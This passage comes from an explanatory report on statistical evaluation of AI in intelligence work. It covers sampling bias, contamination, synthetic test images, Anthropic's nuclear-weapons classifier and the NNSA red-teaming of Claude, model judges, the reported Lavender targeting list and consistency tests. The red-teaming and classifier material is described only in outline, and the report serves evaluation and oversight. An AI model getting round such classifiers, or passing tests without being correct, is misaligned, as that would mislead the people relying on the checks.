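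The first danger is verification bias. Suppose the agency in Case A has used its model for a month at the loose setting and now wants to try a replacement on the same images. Analysts opened the 10,890 flagged images and found 900 important ones. Nobody opened the rest, so the 100 important images that the old model missed are labeled unimportant in the archive. The new model finds 850 of the 900 and 80 of the 100. Its true recall is 93 percent, against 90 percent for the old model. Scored against the archive, the old model has a recall of 100 percent and the new one 94 percent, and the 80 important images that only the new model found count as false alarms.

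Analysts could correct this by opening a random sample of unflagged images, but that would be slow because only about one in 9,900 is important. It's more efficient to sample more heavily from images that scored just below the threshold and then weight the results. If analysts open one in ten of those images, each important one they find counts as ten. They still need to check some low-scoring images, because a model can be badly wrong about a kind of object that wasn't in its training data. The number to open depends on how precise an estimate the agency needs.

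Historical episodes have a similar bias. Governments investigate and declassify cases in which something dramatic happened, so a test set drawn from them might contain twenty famous surprise attacks and no false alarms. An assistant that predicted an attack every time would get all twenty right. The set should also include troop build-ups that didn't lead to an attack, and weeks when nothing unusual happened.

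Hindsight is harder to remove, because people who know how a crisis ended tend to think the evidence pointed that way all along, and will mark down a cautious draft that was reasonable given what was known. They may also fill the folder mostly with reports that turned out to matter. Testers should include everything the original analysts received during the period, including misleading reports. They should also record two reference answers, one for what happened and one for what the evidence supported at the time. The second should come from experts who don't know the outcome, which in practice means choosing obscure episodes.

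#### When the model has already read the ending

Language models add a further problem, *contamination*, which occurs when a model's training data include the test cases or their answers. Suppose testers give the Case B assistant a folder of reports from January 2022 on Russian troops near Ukraine. A model trained on later news of the invasion could draft a confident, correct warning without using the folder.

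Testers can check for contamination in three ways. They can ask the question without supplying the folder and see whether the model still gets it right. They can rewrite the folder so that the evidence points the other way and see whether the draft changes. Or they can compare the model's accuracy on episodes that ended before and after its training cutoff. If the model gets 18 of 20 right before the cutoff and 12 of 20 after, contamination is one likely reason, though the later cases may also have been harder.

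The best way to prevent a model from recalling the outcome of a past case is to use episodes that ended after its training cutoff, with web search turned off. Classified cases help only if the outcome stayed secret as well as the reports. Changing names and dates is less reliable, since a model may recognise a famous crisis from its geography and troop numbers. Even a case that works for one model may not work for the next version, because the newer training data may include it.

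Image models can have the same problem in a less obvious form. If an agency splits its images randomly into training and test sets, photographs of the same airfield taken a day apart may end up in both, so a model can score well by memorizing the airfield. Keeping all images of a site in the same set prevents this. The Department of Defense describes setting aside 10 to 30 percent of the data for testing, with some of that portion reserved for independent testers, and recommends that testers help decide how to divide the data.

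### Simulated images

An agency that creates a test image knows what is in it. It can produce thousands of examples of a launcher that its satellites have photographed only twice. It can also change one thing at a time, such as adding haze to an otherwise identical scene, so that any drop in recall can be attributed to the haze. A review by Dutch and Swedish defence researchers, *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues, 2026), found much less work on synthetic data for testing than for training. It cites a study in which simulated scenes reproduced many of the trends seen in real tests of object detectors, but warns that such results are only as good as the simulation.

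A 2019 spacecraft navigation competition shows how misleading a simulation can be. Teams trained models on synthetic images to work out a satellite's position and orientation. The organisers ranked them on synthetic test images, but also had real photographs of a mock-up. *Unreasonable Confidence from Simulator Misspecification* (Dolgov, 2026) reports that the top ten entries' error scores were between 2.7 and 40 times as high on the real photographs as on the synthetic ones. The winner had the largest increase and would have come third on the real photographs, where the runner-up would have won.

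Dolgov then tested a simple model on a newer version of the data. The model gave a range for each estimate of the satellite's orientation, calibrated on synthetic images so that the range would contain the true answer 90 percent of the time. On real photographs taken under a harsh lamp imitating the sun, the range contained the true answer only 9 to 15 percent of the time. More training images and richer image features cut the model's rotation error from about 95 degrees to 59 on synthetic images, but only from 117 to 114 on the harshly lit photographs, where random guessing would give about 126. A team that tested only on synthetic images would have greatly overestimated its progress.

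All of these models had also trained on synthetic images, which gave them an advantage on the synthetic test. A simulated test might make a model trained on real photographs look worse than it is.

The same gap appears in training. In *Training with synthetic data for drone detection in thermal imagery*, Liiv, Soodla and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on different mixtures of synthetic and real images and tested them on 3,000 real thermal images. They used mean average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that rewards finding the drones, avoiding false alarms and drawing an accurate box around each drone. The large version of a detector called RF-DETR scored 0.463 after training on 20,000 synthetic images and 0.698 after training on 100 real ones. Training on the synthetic images first and then the real ones gave 0.713. Much of the difference between the first two scores came from how accurately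 the boxes were placed, since the scores were 0.880 and 0.972 when less accurate boxes were accepted. The synthetic drones were nearly uniform silhouettes, whereas real drones heat up unevenly.

The gap was narrower in *Object Fidelity Diffusion for Remote Sensing Image Generation*, a 2025 paper on generated aerial and satellite images. A detector trained only on generated images scored 45.7 out of 100 on the same kind of measure, compared with 52.8 for one trained on real images. Because the gap varies, an agency has to measure it for its own simulator and sensor.

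One way to check a simulator is to collect a few hundred real images, simulate the same scenes, and run several models on both sets. If the models make similar mistakes and rank in the same order on both, the agency has some reason to trust the simulator on similar scenes. The Department of Defense also suggests principal components analysis, which finds the main ways in which the items in a dataset vary. If real and synthetic images vary in very different ways, the simulator probably has a flaw. Passing these checks for desert scenes is little evidence that the simulator works for forests, so the agency should approve a synthetic test set only for a stated use.

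### Staged exercises and planted items

A staged exercise avoids the problem of simulated light and heat. The agency parks real vehicles at a test range, hides some of them, sets out decoys, and photographs everything with the sensor it will use in practice. It logs where it put each vehicle and decoy, and the log supplies the reference answers. But the vehicles and the people hiding them usually come from the agency's own side, which may not have the adversary's equipment or know its latest tricks. A few days at one range also cover only a little of the world's terrain and weather.

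Case B allows a version that takes less work. Testers can write a fictional folder, so that they know all the facts, and include a forged report and two sources that contradict each other to see whether the draft handles them properly. Invented folders tend to be tidier than real ones, so it's better to start from a real folder and alter it.

Testers can also plant known items in the live queue, much as airport X-ray machines add images of weapons to pictures of passengers' bags. Suppose the agency in Case A adds 200 altered images, each showing a launcher, to a month's queue of a million. The model flags 170 of them, and analysts recognise 150 of those. The model's recall on the planted images is 85 percent, but the model and analysts together catch only 75 percent, which an ordinary test set would not show.

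Somebody must keep a secret list of the planted items and be able to withdraw one before it reaches a commander. The agency also has to delete them from its records afterwards, or they may end up in next year's training data. Adding 200 launchers to 1,000 important images is a large increase, which could make analysts more alert than usual. Planting fewer each month over a longer period would disturb the work less. Even then, the test measures only how well the system finds the kinds of things testers thought to plant.

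### The nuclear classifier

In August 2025, the AI company Anthropic announced a classifier for detecting signs of nuclear weapons development in conversations with its Claude models. Anthropic built it with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for the country's nuclear weapons. The two had worked together since April 2024, when NNSA experts began trying to get dangerous nuclear information out of Claude. They did this in a top secret environment, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024).

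The NNSA and Anthropic could not give each other real examples, because much of what the NNSA knows about recognizing worrying questions is classified and Anthropic had to protect the privacy of the users whose conversations it holds. The NNSA therefore wrote a list of warning signs at a classification level it could share, and Anthropic turned the list into a classifier. To test it, Anthropic used example prompts from the NNSA to generate more than 300 synthetic ones, a figure given in FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. Some were harmful and some harmless. The NNSA checked whether the classifier's scores matched the intended labels, and Anthropic refined the classifier and repeated the process.

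In this preliminary test, the classifier caught 94.8 percent of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2 percent. The only errors were missed harmful prompts, which made up 3.8 percent of all prompts and 5.2 percent of the harmful ones. This implies that about 73 percent of the test prompts were harmful. With 300 prompts, that would be about 220 harmful and 80 harmless.

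Real traffic contains a far smaller share of harmful conversations than the test, so most flags could be false even with a low false positive rate, as in Case A. The test produced no false alarms, but 80 harmless prompts are too few to rule out a false positive rate of 3 percent.

The reference answers may also share errors with the classifier. Anthropic built the classifier from the NNSA's list of warning signs and the test from the NNSA's examples, and the NNSA then checked the results. If the NNSA left a route to a weapon off its list, perhaps because mentioning it would reveal a secret, the test might well omit it too. The 94.8 percent is best read as the proportion of known, shareable warning signs that the classifier detects.

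Anthropic then ran the classifier on a portion of live Claude traffic, which contained more grey areas than the synthetic prompts. When the Middle East and nuclear weapons were in the news, the classifier wrongly flagged some conversations that were only about current events, a weakness the synthetic test had not revealed. A second tool, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly identified them as harmless.

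The live system was also accidentally tested with planted items when Anthropic staff who didn't know about the classifier sent Claude deliberately dangerous prompts as part of their routine work. The classifier caught these prompts. This is better evidence than the synthetic test in one respect, because the staff weren't writing with the classifier in mind. But Anthropic didn't report the number of prompts, or the classifier's recall or false positive rate on live traffic. To estimate recall, somebody would have to read a sample of the conversations the classifier didn't flag, which brings back the privacy problem.

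Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, has a more basic objection. She argues that the classifier is moot if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets. A perfect score on the test prompts would not resolve this objection about effectiveness.

Anthropic also needs the NNSA's help to keep the test set current. In February 2026, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology (PBS NewsHour, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*, 2026). The Department of Energy began reviewing its contracts with the company, according to Salem's *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*. If the partnership ended, Anthropic could still generate new prompts, but it would lose the government experts who checked the results.

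## What a small labelled sample can prove

Reference answers take so much expert time that an agency may have only a few dozen or a few hundred of them. Suppose testers check 60 outputs and find that 54, or 90 percent, are correct. Another 60 would have contained a different mix of easy and hard cases, so the system's true accuracy may be higher or lower than 90 percent. A *confidence interval* is a range of values for the true accuracy that fit the result reasonably well. Testers usually work at the 95 percent level, which means that if they repeated the exercise many times, about 95 percent of their intervals would contain the true accuracy.

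The textbook interval is the observed rate plus or minus a margin:

margin = 1.96 × √(observed rate × (1 − observed rate) ÷ number of cases)

If a system gets 54 out of 60 cases right, the textbook 95 percent interval for its true accuracy is 82 to 98 percent. If it got all 60 right, the margin would be zero, which would wrongly imply that it never makes a mistake. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of small tests with known true accuracy. With 100 cases per test, the textbook 95 percent intervals contained the true value only 92.5 percent of the time. They recommend the *Wilson interval* or a simple Bayesian one instead.

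The Wilson interval calculates a margin for each possible true rate and keeps the rates that could plausibly have produced the observed score. If the true rate were 80 percent, most samples of 60 would score within about 10 points of it, so a score of 90 percent is only just believable. Lower rates drop out. With *p* as the observed rate, *n* as the number of cases and *z* as 1.96, the limits are:

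(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

| Correct | Textbook interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 54 of 60 | 82% to 98% | 80% to 95% |
| 60 of 60 | 100% to 100% | 94% to 100% |
| 540 of 600 | 88% to 92% | 87% to 92% |

An agency that requires 85 percent accuracy should compare that figure with the lower limit of the confidence interval. By that standard, 54 correct out of 60 is not enough but 540 out of 600 is, although both are 90 percent. Ten times as many labels reduce the interval only to about a third of its width. The interval accounts only for chance in which cases were sampled, not for wrong reference answers or a test set that doesn't resemble real use.

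Comparing two systems takes even more labels. Suppose a rival gets 51 of the same 60 cases right. Only the cases that exactly one system got right help to separate them, perhaps five for the first system and two for the rival. If the systems were equally good, a split at least this uneven would still occur 45 percent of the time, so the agency has almost no evidence about which is better. Many published comparisons omit this calculation. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) cites a finding that only 16 percent of more than 400 benchmark papers report any statistics.

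### When nothing goes wrong

Some failures are so serious that testers hope to see none. In Case B, one might be citing a source report that doesn't exist. If the assistant does this in 1 percent of drafts, the chance that *n* independent drafts all avoid it is 0.99 to the power *n*, which first drops below 5 percent at 299 drafts. Testers who find no invented reports in 299 independent drafts can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 percent.

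To claim with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below *f*, a tester needs ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − *f*) trials without a failure. Because ln(0.05) is about −3, the failure rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ *n* after *n* clean trials. A claim of "below 0.1 percent" therefore needs about 3,000 clean trials. A nuclear classifier with a false positive rate of 3 percent would have about a 9 percent chance of producing no false alarms on 80 harmless prompts.

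Good systems often fail under this rule. An assistant that fails on 0.5 percent of drafts, half the 1 percent limit, has only a 22 percent chance of completing 299 drafts without a failure. The agency can decide beforehand to tolerate one failure, but then it needs 473 drafts. It can't add another 174 after seeing one failure in the first 299, because that gives the system two chances to pass. An assistant with a failure rate of exactly 1 percent would then pass about 7.6 percent of the time instead of 5 percent. The developers also can't fix the fault and rerun the same 299 drafts, because those drafts would then mostly test whether the fix worked.

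The trials must also be independent. In Case A, the 300 images might show 30 airfields, with ten images of each. If the model always gets all ten images of an airfield right or all ten wrong, the agency really has 30 trials, and 30 trials without an error support only the claim that the error rate is below 10 percent. Usually the effective number of trials is between 30 and 300. Bowyer and colleagues found that the usual adjustment for such clusters also gives unreliable intervals in small tests, and they prefer a Bayesian model that estimates how much the clusters differ.

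### Looking for misses in Case A

To estimate recall in Case A, analysts have to sample both the 10,890 images the model flags each month and the 989,110 it doesn't. If they open a random 600 of the flagged images and find 50 important ones (8.3 percent), they can estimate that about 900 of all the flagged images are important, with an interval from about 690 to 1,180.

They then open 3,000 random unflagged images and find nothing important. With a sample of that size, up to 0.1 percent of the unflagged images, or about 990, could still be important. Recall could therefore be anywhere from 100 percent down to 900 ÷ (900 + 990), or 48 percent. With the low figure of 690 for the flagged images, the lower limit would be 41 percent.

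The true recall is 90 percent, but the analysts had little chance of showing that with this sample. With 100 misses among 989,110 images, a sample of 3,000 contains none of them 74 percent of the time. If it contained one, the analysts would estimate 330 misses and a recall of 73 percent. To show that recall is above 80 percent, they would have to open about 60,000 unflagged images, and they could expect to find about six misses. At 5,000 images a month, that would take a year of their reading time.

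### Sampling by score

Sampling more heavily just below the threshold, a form of *stratified sampling*, can narrow the range for recall without opening more images. Suppose 20,000 of the unflagged images scored just below the threshold and contain 80 of the 100 misses.

| | 3,000 images at random | 2,000 near the threshold, 1,000 others |
|---|---|---|
| Near-threshold images opened | about 61 | 2,000 |
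| Misses found among them, on average | 0.2 | 8 |
| Misses still possible among the other 969,110 images, if the sample finds none | about 990 | about 2,900 |

Finding eight misses in a sample of 2,000 images near the threshold implies about 80 misses in that range, with an interval from about 40 to 160. If there were no misses further below the threshold, recall would be between 85 and 96 percent, which is far more useful than knowing only that it is above 48 percent.

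As the last row of the table shows, analysts who concentrate on the near-threshold images learn less about the low-scoring ones. No division of the 3,000 avoids this trade-off, because an even spread gives the lowest ceiling on the number of misses when every sampled image turns out to be unimportant. The narrower range therefore depends on the scores being good, and the agency needs separate evidence that they are. That evidence could come from planted images, or from a list of important objects that human sources or intercepted messages located without the model's help. If the model gave very low scores to only two out of 200 such objects, the agency could worry much less about the low-scoring images, at least for the kinds of object on the list.

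*Score-weighted sampling* drops the two groups and makes each image's chance of selection rise with its score. The estimate is right on average even if the scores are poor, as long as every image has some chance of selection. But it can vary widely from sample to sample. An important image that had a 1 in 1,000 chance of selection counts as 1,000 misses, so finding one would lower estimated recall to below 50 percent.

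Researchers have tried to address this weakness by choosing which cases experts label. In *Active Statistical Inference*, Zrnic and Candès (2024) send experts the cases on which a model is least certain, and report reaching the same accuracy with far fewer labels on polling, census and protein data. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) warns that poor uncertainty scores can produce noisy estimates and wide intervals. In *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL*, Ma and Candès (2026) try to fix this with a method, OPAL, that learns from the data how strongly to favour uncertain cases. Its tests included medical images, but not images in which somebody was trying to fool the model. Good camouflage makes a model confidently wrong, so a method that favours uncertain cases will rarely send those images to an expert.

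### Correcting a model judge

Case B allows another way to save expert time. An expert might need an hour to check one draft. A *model judge*, an AI model that scores another model's outputs, can mark thousands overnight, but its marks are biased. *Prediction-powered inference*, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), measures the bias on a small expert-checked sample and subtracts it from the judge's result on the large set.

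Suppose the judge passes 82 percent of 10,000 drafts. Experts check a random 200 of these, without seeing the judge's marks:

| | Experts pass | Experts fail |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge passes** | 136 | 24 |
| **Judge fails** | 6 | 34 |

On these 200 drafts, the judge passes 80 percent and the experts pass 71 percent, so the judge's pass rate is 9 points too high. The corrected estimate is 82 − 9, or 73 percent.

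The experts' 200 marks would have given an estimate of 71 percent on their own, so the point of using the judge is to reduce the margin of error. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give a formula for pass/fail marks. Let *p* be the judge's pass rate on the *N* drafts that it marked, *d* the share of the *n* expert-checked drafts on which the two disagree, and *b* the judge's bias. Then:

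margin = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*N* + (*d* − *b*²)/*n*)

The judge and the experts disagree on 30 of the 200 drafts, or 15 percent, so the margin is 5.3 points. With the experts' marks alone, it would be 6.3 points. Adding 10,000 judge marks therefore narrows the margin about as much as 84 more expert checks would. A million more judge marks would barely help, because nearly all of the remaining uncertainty comes from the 200 drafts used to measure the bias. Even with unlimited judge marks, the margin would be 5.2 points.

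A poor judge can make the estimate less precise. If the judge and the experts disagreed on 25 percent of drafts, and the judge's bias stayed the same, the margin would be 6.9 points, and the agency would do better to ignore the judge. *PPI++* (2023) solves this by weighting the judge, usually between 0 and 1, according to how well its marks track the experts'. In Case B the best weight is about 0.7, so the estimate becomes 71 + 0.7 × (82 − 80), or 72.4 percent, with a margin of about 5.0 points.

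### How many labels a judge saves

Arawjo measured the savings in simulations with 1,000 judge-marked items. They depend on the squared correlation between the judge's marks and the experts', which is 0 for a useless judge and 1 for a perfect one. At 0.4, each expert label did the work of about 1.5. At 0.6 it did the work of about 2.3, and at 0.2 the gain was close to nothing. The usual approximation for the number of labels that experts would have needed on their own is:

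effective labels = *n* ÷ (1 − squared correlation × (1 − *n*/*N*))

The Case B judge has a squared correlation of 0.38 with the experts, so under PPI++ its 200 expert checks are about as informative as 320 would be without the judge. The judge moderately reduces the number of expert checks needed, but it is hardly a replacement for them.

Researchers often check that a judge agrees well with people and then use its marks uncorrected. Arawjo found this unsafe even when agreement is high. With pass/fail marks, a judge with a kappa of 0.81 could still lead researchers to find a difference between two equally good systems about 37 percent of the time, instead of the intended 5 percent. In an invented example, a student adds instructions that make an assistant write more plainly, and so more briefly, but the judge gives longer answers higher marks. On the judge's raw marks, the new version is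 0.08 points behind the old one on a 25-point scale. After correction with 15 human-marked items per version, it is 1.43 points ahead, close to the true gain of 1.5.

The correction works only if the drafts the experts check are a random sample. If they instead check drafts that readers complained about, they measure the judge's bias on unusually bad drafts. The developers must also not use the sampled drafts to adjust the judge, or its errors will look smaller than they are. Arawjo recommends at least 30 human labels for each system under test.

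Other versions of prediction-powered inference suit particular jobs. An AI judge may be reliable on drafts about trade but not on drafts about a leader's intentions, and *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (2024) uses such differences to get narrower confidence intervals. For record triage, *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) adapts the method to estimate the precision of the top few search results.

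The Rogan–Gladen estimator, an older method, uses the judge's error rates to correct its pass rate. In Case B the judge passes 96 percent of the drafts that experts pass and 41 percent of those they fail. From the judge's overall pass rate of 82 percent, the estimator calculates that experts would pass 75 percent of drafts. The margin of error is about 8 points, which is wider than the margin from the experts' marks alone. Chen and colleagues prove that in large samples the estimator is always less precise than prediction-powered inference.

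Reusing a judge's error rates for every new model saves an agency from measuring them again, but it can reverse a comparison. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that on a set of biology questions, judges were much better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the answers came from one model than from another. Reusing one model's error rates produced a confident finding that the better model was worse. The same could happen in Case B if a new version of the assistant writes more fluently and the judge scores fluent answers too highly, so each new version needs its own expert-checked sample.

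### The reported check of Lavender

*‘Lavender’*, Yuval Abraham's investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call, reports that Israeli intelligence personnel used a sample of this size to decide whether to rely on a system that marked people as targets. Its sources, six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, said the machine-learning system, called Lavender, gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. In October 2023, about two weeks into the war, personnel reportedly checked a random sample of several hundred people it had selected and found it 90 percent accurate at identifying affiliation with Hamas. The army then approved its sweeping use. At its peak, Lavender had marked some 37,000 people.

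The sample was large enough for a rough estimate. Because it came from people the system had already selected, the 90 percent figure measures precision, the share of selected people who were correctly marked. If the reviewers checked 300 people and found 270 correctly marked, the Wilson interval is 86 to 93 percent. Among 37,000 marked people, that range implies that about 2,600 to 5,100 were wrongly marked.

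Such a sample can be used to estimate how many people on the list are wrongly marked, but not which ones. In Case A, an analyst sorts the true flags from the false ones by opening each image. Abraham's sources said officers often spent about 20 seconds on each junior suspect, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. That check would miss any man who was wrongly marked.

The 90 percent figure also applies only to the threshold in force when the sample was taken. One officer said that the army lowered the threshold when it ran short of targets, and that the number of people marked changed all the time. Suppose the reviewers had sampled from a list of 20,000 people with a precision of 90 percent, and the army later added 17,000 lower-scoring people, of whom 60 percent were militants. Precision over the whole list would drop to 76 percent, with about 8,800 people wrongly marked. These list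 sizes are invented, since no breakdown is public. The reviewers would have needed a new sample each time the threshold changed.

What counted as a correct answer is just as uncertain. The reviewers reportedly checked whether people were affiliated with Hamas, which also ran Gaza's government. Sources said the definition of an operative was at times broad enough to include police and civil defence workers, and that the training data included some civil defence workers. A reviewer using that definition would mark the system as correct when it identified those people as operatives. The reviewers may also have relied on the same surveillance records as the system, in which case they would have shared some of its mistakes.

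Some errors arose after the stage that the sample tested. One officer said that most of Lavender's mistakes happened when a target had given his phone to a son, a brother or a stranger, who was then bombed in his place. A reviewer could correctly confirm that the phone's original owner belonged to Hamas without knowing who was carrying it. Precision also doesn't measure the harm to other people in the house. Two sources said the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior operative.

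Israel's military disputes the central claims. It told the Guardian that it uses no AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether someone is one. It called the system at issue "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts must independently verify that each target is lawful. If analysts did this, they might have caught many of the errors in a list with a 10 percent error rate before those errors led to a strike.

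The denial that any such tool exists is hard to reconcile with the military's own public statements. In February 2023, the head of data science at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, gave a presentation on a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists" (Human Rights Watch, 2024). Human Rights Watch believes this was Lavender or something built on the same technology. The tool learned from known suspects and a large unlabelled population. These training data contain no confirmed civilians, so developers can't use them to measure directly how often the tool flags civilians.

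How officers used the scores is much less certain, because those accounts come from anonymous sources. Human Rights Watch could not document when or where the military used these tools, or what other intelligence it combined with them. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, says that outsiders cannot fully judge the reports unless the IDF gives them access to its systems. Nobody has published the sample, its exact size or the rules the reviewers used to decide who belonged to Hamas.

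## Tests that need no correct answer

Every method so far has needed at least a few reference answers, which software testers often don't have. They call any procedure that checks whether a program's output is correct an *oracle*, and the lack of one the *oracle problem*. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026), a review of research on the subject, gives the example of a function that checks whether a year is a leap year. An oracle for that is easy to write because people already know the answers. For most real programs they don't, and finding them by hand takes a lot of work.

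When testers have no correct answer to check against, they compare several outputs with each other. If two outputs can't both be right, at least one is wrong, even if nobody can say which.

### Metamorphic tests

A *metamorphic test* changes an input in a way that should have a predictable effect on the output, then checks for that effect. *Detecting and Understanding Vulnerabilities in Fully Homomorphic Encryption Frameworks* (2026) explains the idea with a program that calculates sines. A tester may not know the sine of 1.234, but does know that sin(*x*) = sin(π − *x*). If the program returns different values for 1.234 and π − 1.234, it has a fault.

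AI systems allow similar tests:

| Change | What should happen | How a bad system could still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Rotate a satellite image (Case A) | The model gives the same answer | It misses the launcher both times |
| Translate a text, then translate it back | The meaning survives | The second translation reverses the first one's mistake |
| Swap a minor official's name throughout the folder (Case B) | The judgments stay the same | It ignores the folder and writes what it remembers |
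| Remove the source that the main judgment rests on (Case B) | The judgment changes or becomes less confident | It hedges more whenever the folder gets shorter |

A system can easily pass the translation test with a wrong translation. Suppose an English report uses the word "tank" for a water tank. The system picks the Russian word for an armoured vehicle, then translates that word back as "tank". The English matches the original, but a Russian reader would look for an armoured vehicle.

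Testers also have to be right about how a change should affect the model's output. If they turn an image upside down, the shadows may point in a direction that never occurs at that site, and the model may be reacting to the shadows. A new name may suggest a different rank or ethnic group. An analyst should therefore check a sample of the altered inputs before anyone counts failures.

Testers can use failures to calculate a minimum error rate without any labels. If they rotate 10,000 images in Case A and the model changes its answer on 300, each of those pairs contains one wrong answer, so at least 300 of the 20,000 answers, or 1.5 percent, are wrong. The true figure could be much higher, because the test doesn't count images on which the model was wrong both times, and even a program that never flags anything would pass every rotation test.

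Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, tested whether the chess program Leela Chess Zero evaluates equivalent positions consistently. Leela plays far better than any person, so no human can reliably grade its evaluation of a position. But rotating or mirroring a board with no pawns and no castling doesn't change who is winning, so Leela's evaluation shouldn't change either. Across 200,000 such positions, it changed by more than 0.05, on a scale from −1 to 1, in 20.2 percent of cases, and by more than 0.5 in 0.09 percent. An algorithm that searched for failures found up to nine times as many as random sampling did.

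Careful targeting mattered in their legal tests too. They reworded one fact in each of 500 human rights cases and checked whether a model changed its verdict. Rewording a random fact rarely changed the verdict, but rewording the fact the model weighted most heavily flipped half of its findings of no violation. Testers of Case B should therefore start by rewording the sources that a draft relies on most.

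Some changes to a question should push the answer in only one direction. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-turbo, an early OpenAI model, whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects, and then altered the suspects' criminal records and asked again. In 78 cases the model first refused bail and then granted it to the same suspect with a worse record. The equivalent in Case B would be a draft that gives a weaker warning of an attack after testers add a report that the army has called up its reservists.

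Testers have no agreed standard for how many such tests are enough, according to *Test Adequacy for Metamorphic Testing* (2024). Passing more of them makes some kinds of fault less likely, but no number of passes proves that an output is correct.

### Consistency checks on forecasts

Forecasts suit this approach because testers can check them against the rules of probability before the outcomes are known. Suppose the Case B assistant gives a 30 percent chance that a country will test a missile by June and a 20 percent chance that it will do so by September. Any test by June also counts as a test by September, so the September figure should be at least 30 percent. If the assistant gives a 60 percent chance that a ceasefire will last the year and a 55 percent chance that it will break down, the two add up to 115 percent when they should total 100. Testers should ask the two questions in separate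 sessions, because otherwise the model may adjust its second answer to fit the first.

Fluri and colleagues found many such contradictions in GPT-4, OpenAI's best model in 2023. They scored each violation from 0 to 1 and counted those above 0.2:

| Rule | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite sum to 100 percent | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording a question doesn't change the forecast | 30.8% | 12.5% |
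| Totals and records move only one way over time | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Conditional probabilities obey Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

The stronger model did much better on the simple rules but only slightly better on the hardest one.

Consistency would be more useful if it also predicted accuracy. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, using ten consistency rules and questions with known outcomes. They measured accuracy with the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. Forecasters that were more consistent overall also tended to be more accurate, with correlations between 0.49 and 0.85 depending on the questions and the measure of inconsistency.

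The correlation between consistency and accuracy varied widely by rule. It was 0.69 to 0.92 for a rule linking the chance of one event, the chance of a second given the first, and the chance of both. For the rule about opposites, it ranged from 0.67 down to −0.36, so on some questions the more consistent forecasters were less accurate. Paleka and colleagues tested few models, and part of the correlation arises because better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate.

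A forecaster can also be consistent but useless. One that answers 50 percent to every question satisfies the rules about opposites and rewording. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that adjusted its answers to satisfy chosen rules. Its answers became more consistent on those rules but not reliably more accurate.

Newer systems still have the problem. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) found contradictions in the forecasts of GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model from late 2025, even when it could search the news. The researchers trained a small model to reconcile related forecasts by reading the reasoning behind each one, which improved the Brier score by 9.3 percent and reduced the contradictions by 82 to 90 percent. A language model without that training removed all the contradictions, but its Brier score was 4 percent worse than that of the original forecasts,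 so an agency that chose its forecaster by consistency alone would have picked a less accurate one.

*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports better results, with most of the models it tested doing very well on two consistency checks. Those checks compared answers about possible outcomes of the same event, such as two price levels for bitcoin. Contradictions may be easier to avoid in that case than between questions asked separately.

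### Estimating accuracy from agreement

Testers can estimate how accurate several raters are from how often they agree. The raters could be three image models, or two models and an analyst. The simplest version assumes that there are two possible answers, that the raters' errors are independent, and that each rater is equally accurate on positive and negative cases.

Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the accuracies of raters 1 and 2, and *a*₁₂ the share of cases on which they agree. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

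*a*₁₂ = *p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)

Doubling both sides and subtracting 1 gives:

2*a*₁₂ − 1 = (2*p*₁ − 1)(2*p*₂ − 1)

A third rater adds two more equations of the same form, which makes three equations with three unknowns. Multiplying the two that involve rater 1 and dividing by the third leaves only rater 1's accuracy:

(2*p*₁ − 1)² = (2*a*₁₂ − 1)(2*a*₁₃ − 1) ÷ (2*a*₂₃ − 1)

Suppose raters 1 and 2 agree on 74 percent of cases, raters 1 and 3 on 70 percent, and raters 2 and 3 on 65 percent. The right-hand side is 0.48 × 0.40 ÷ 0.30, or 0.64. Its square root is 0.8, so rater 1 is right 90 percent of the time. The same steps give 80 percent for rater 2 and 75 percent for rater 3. The square root could also be −0.8, which would make rater 1 right 10 percent of the time. Three raters who are usually wrong would agree just as often, so testers have to assume that most raters are better than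 chance.

Independence is the assumption most likely to fail. Suppose developers trained raters 1 and 2 on the same images, and the same decoys fool both. Their accuracies are still 90 and 80 percent, but they are both wrong on 5 percent of cases instead of 2 percent, so they agree 80 percent of the time.

| | True accuracy | Estimate if errors are independent | Estimate if raters 1 and 2 share errors |
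|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 90% | 90% | 95% |
| Rater 2 | 80% | 80% | 84% |
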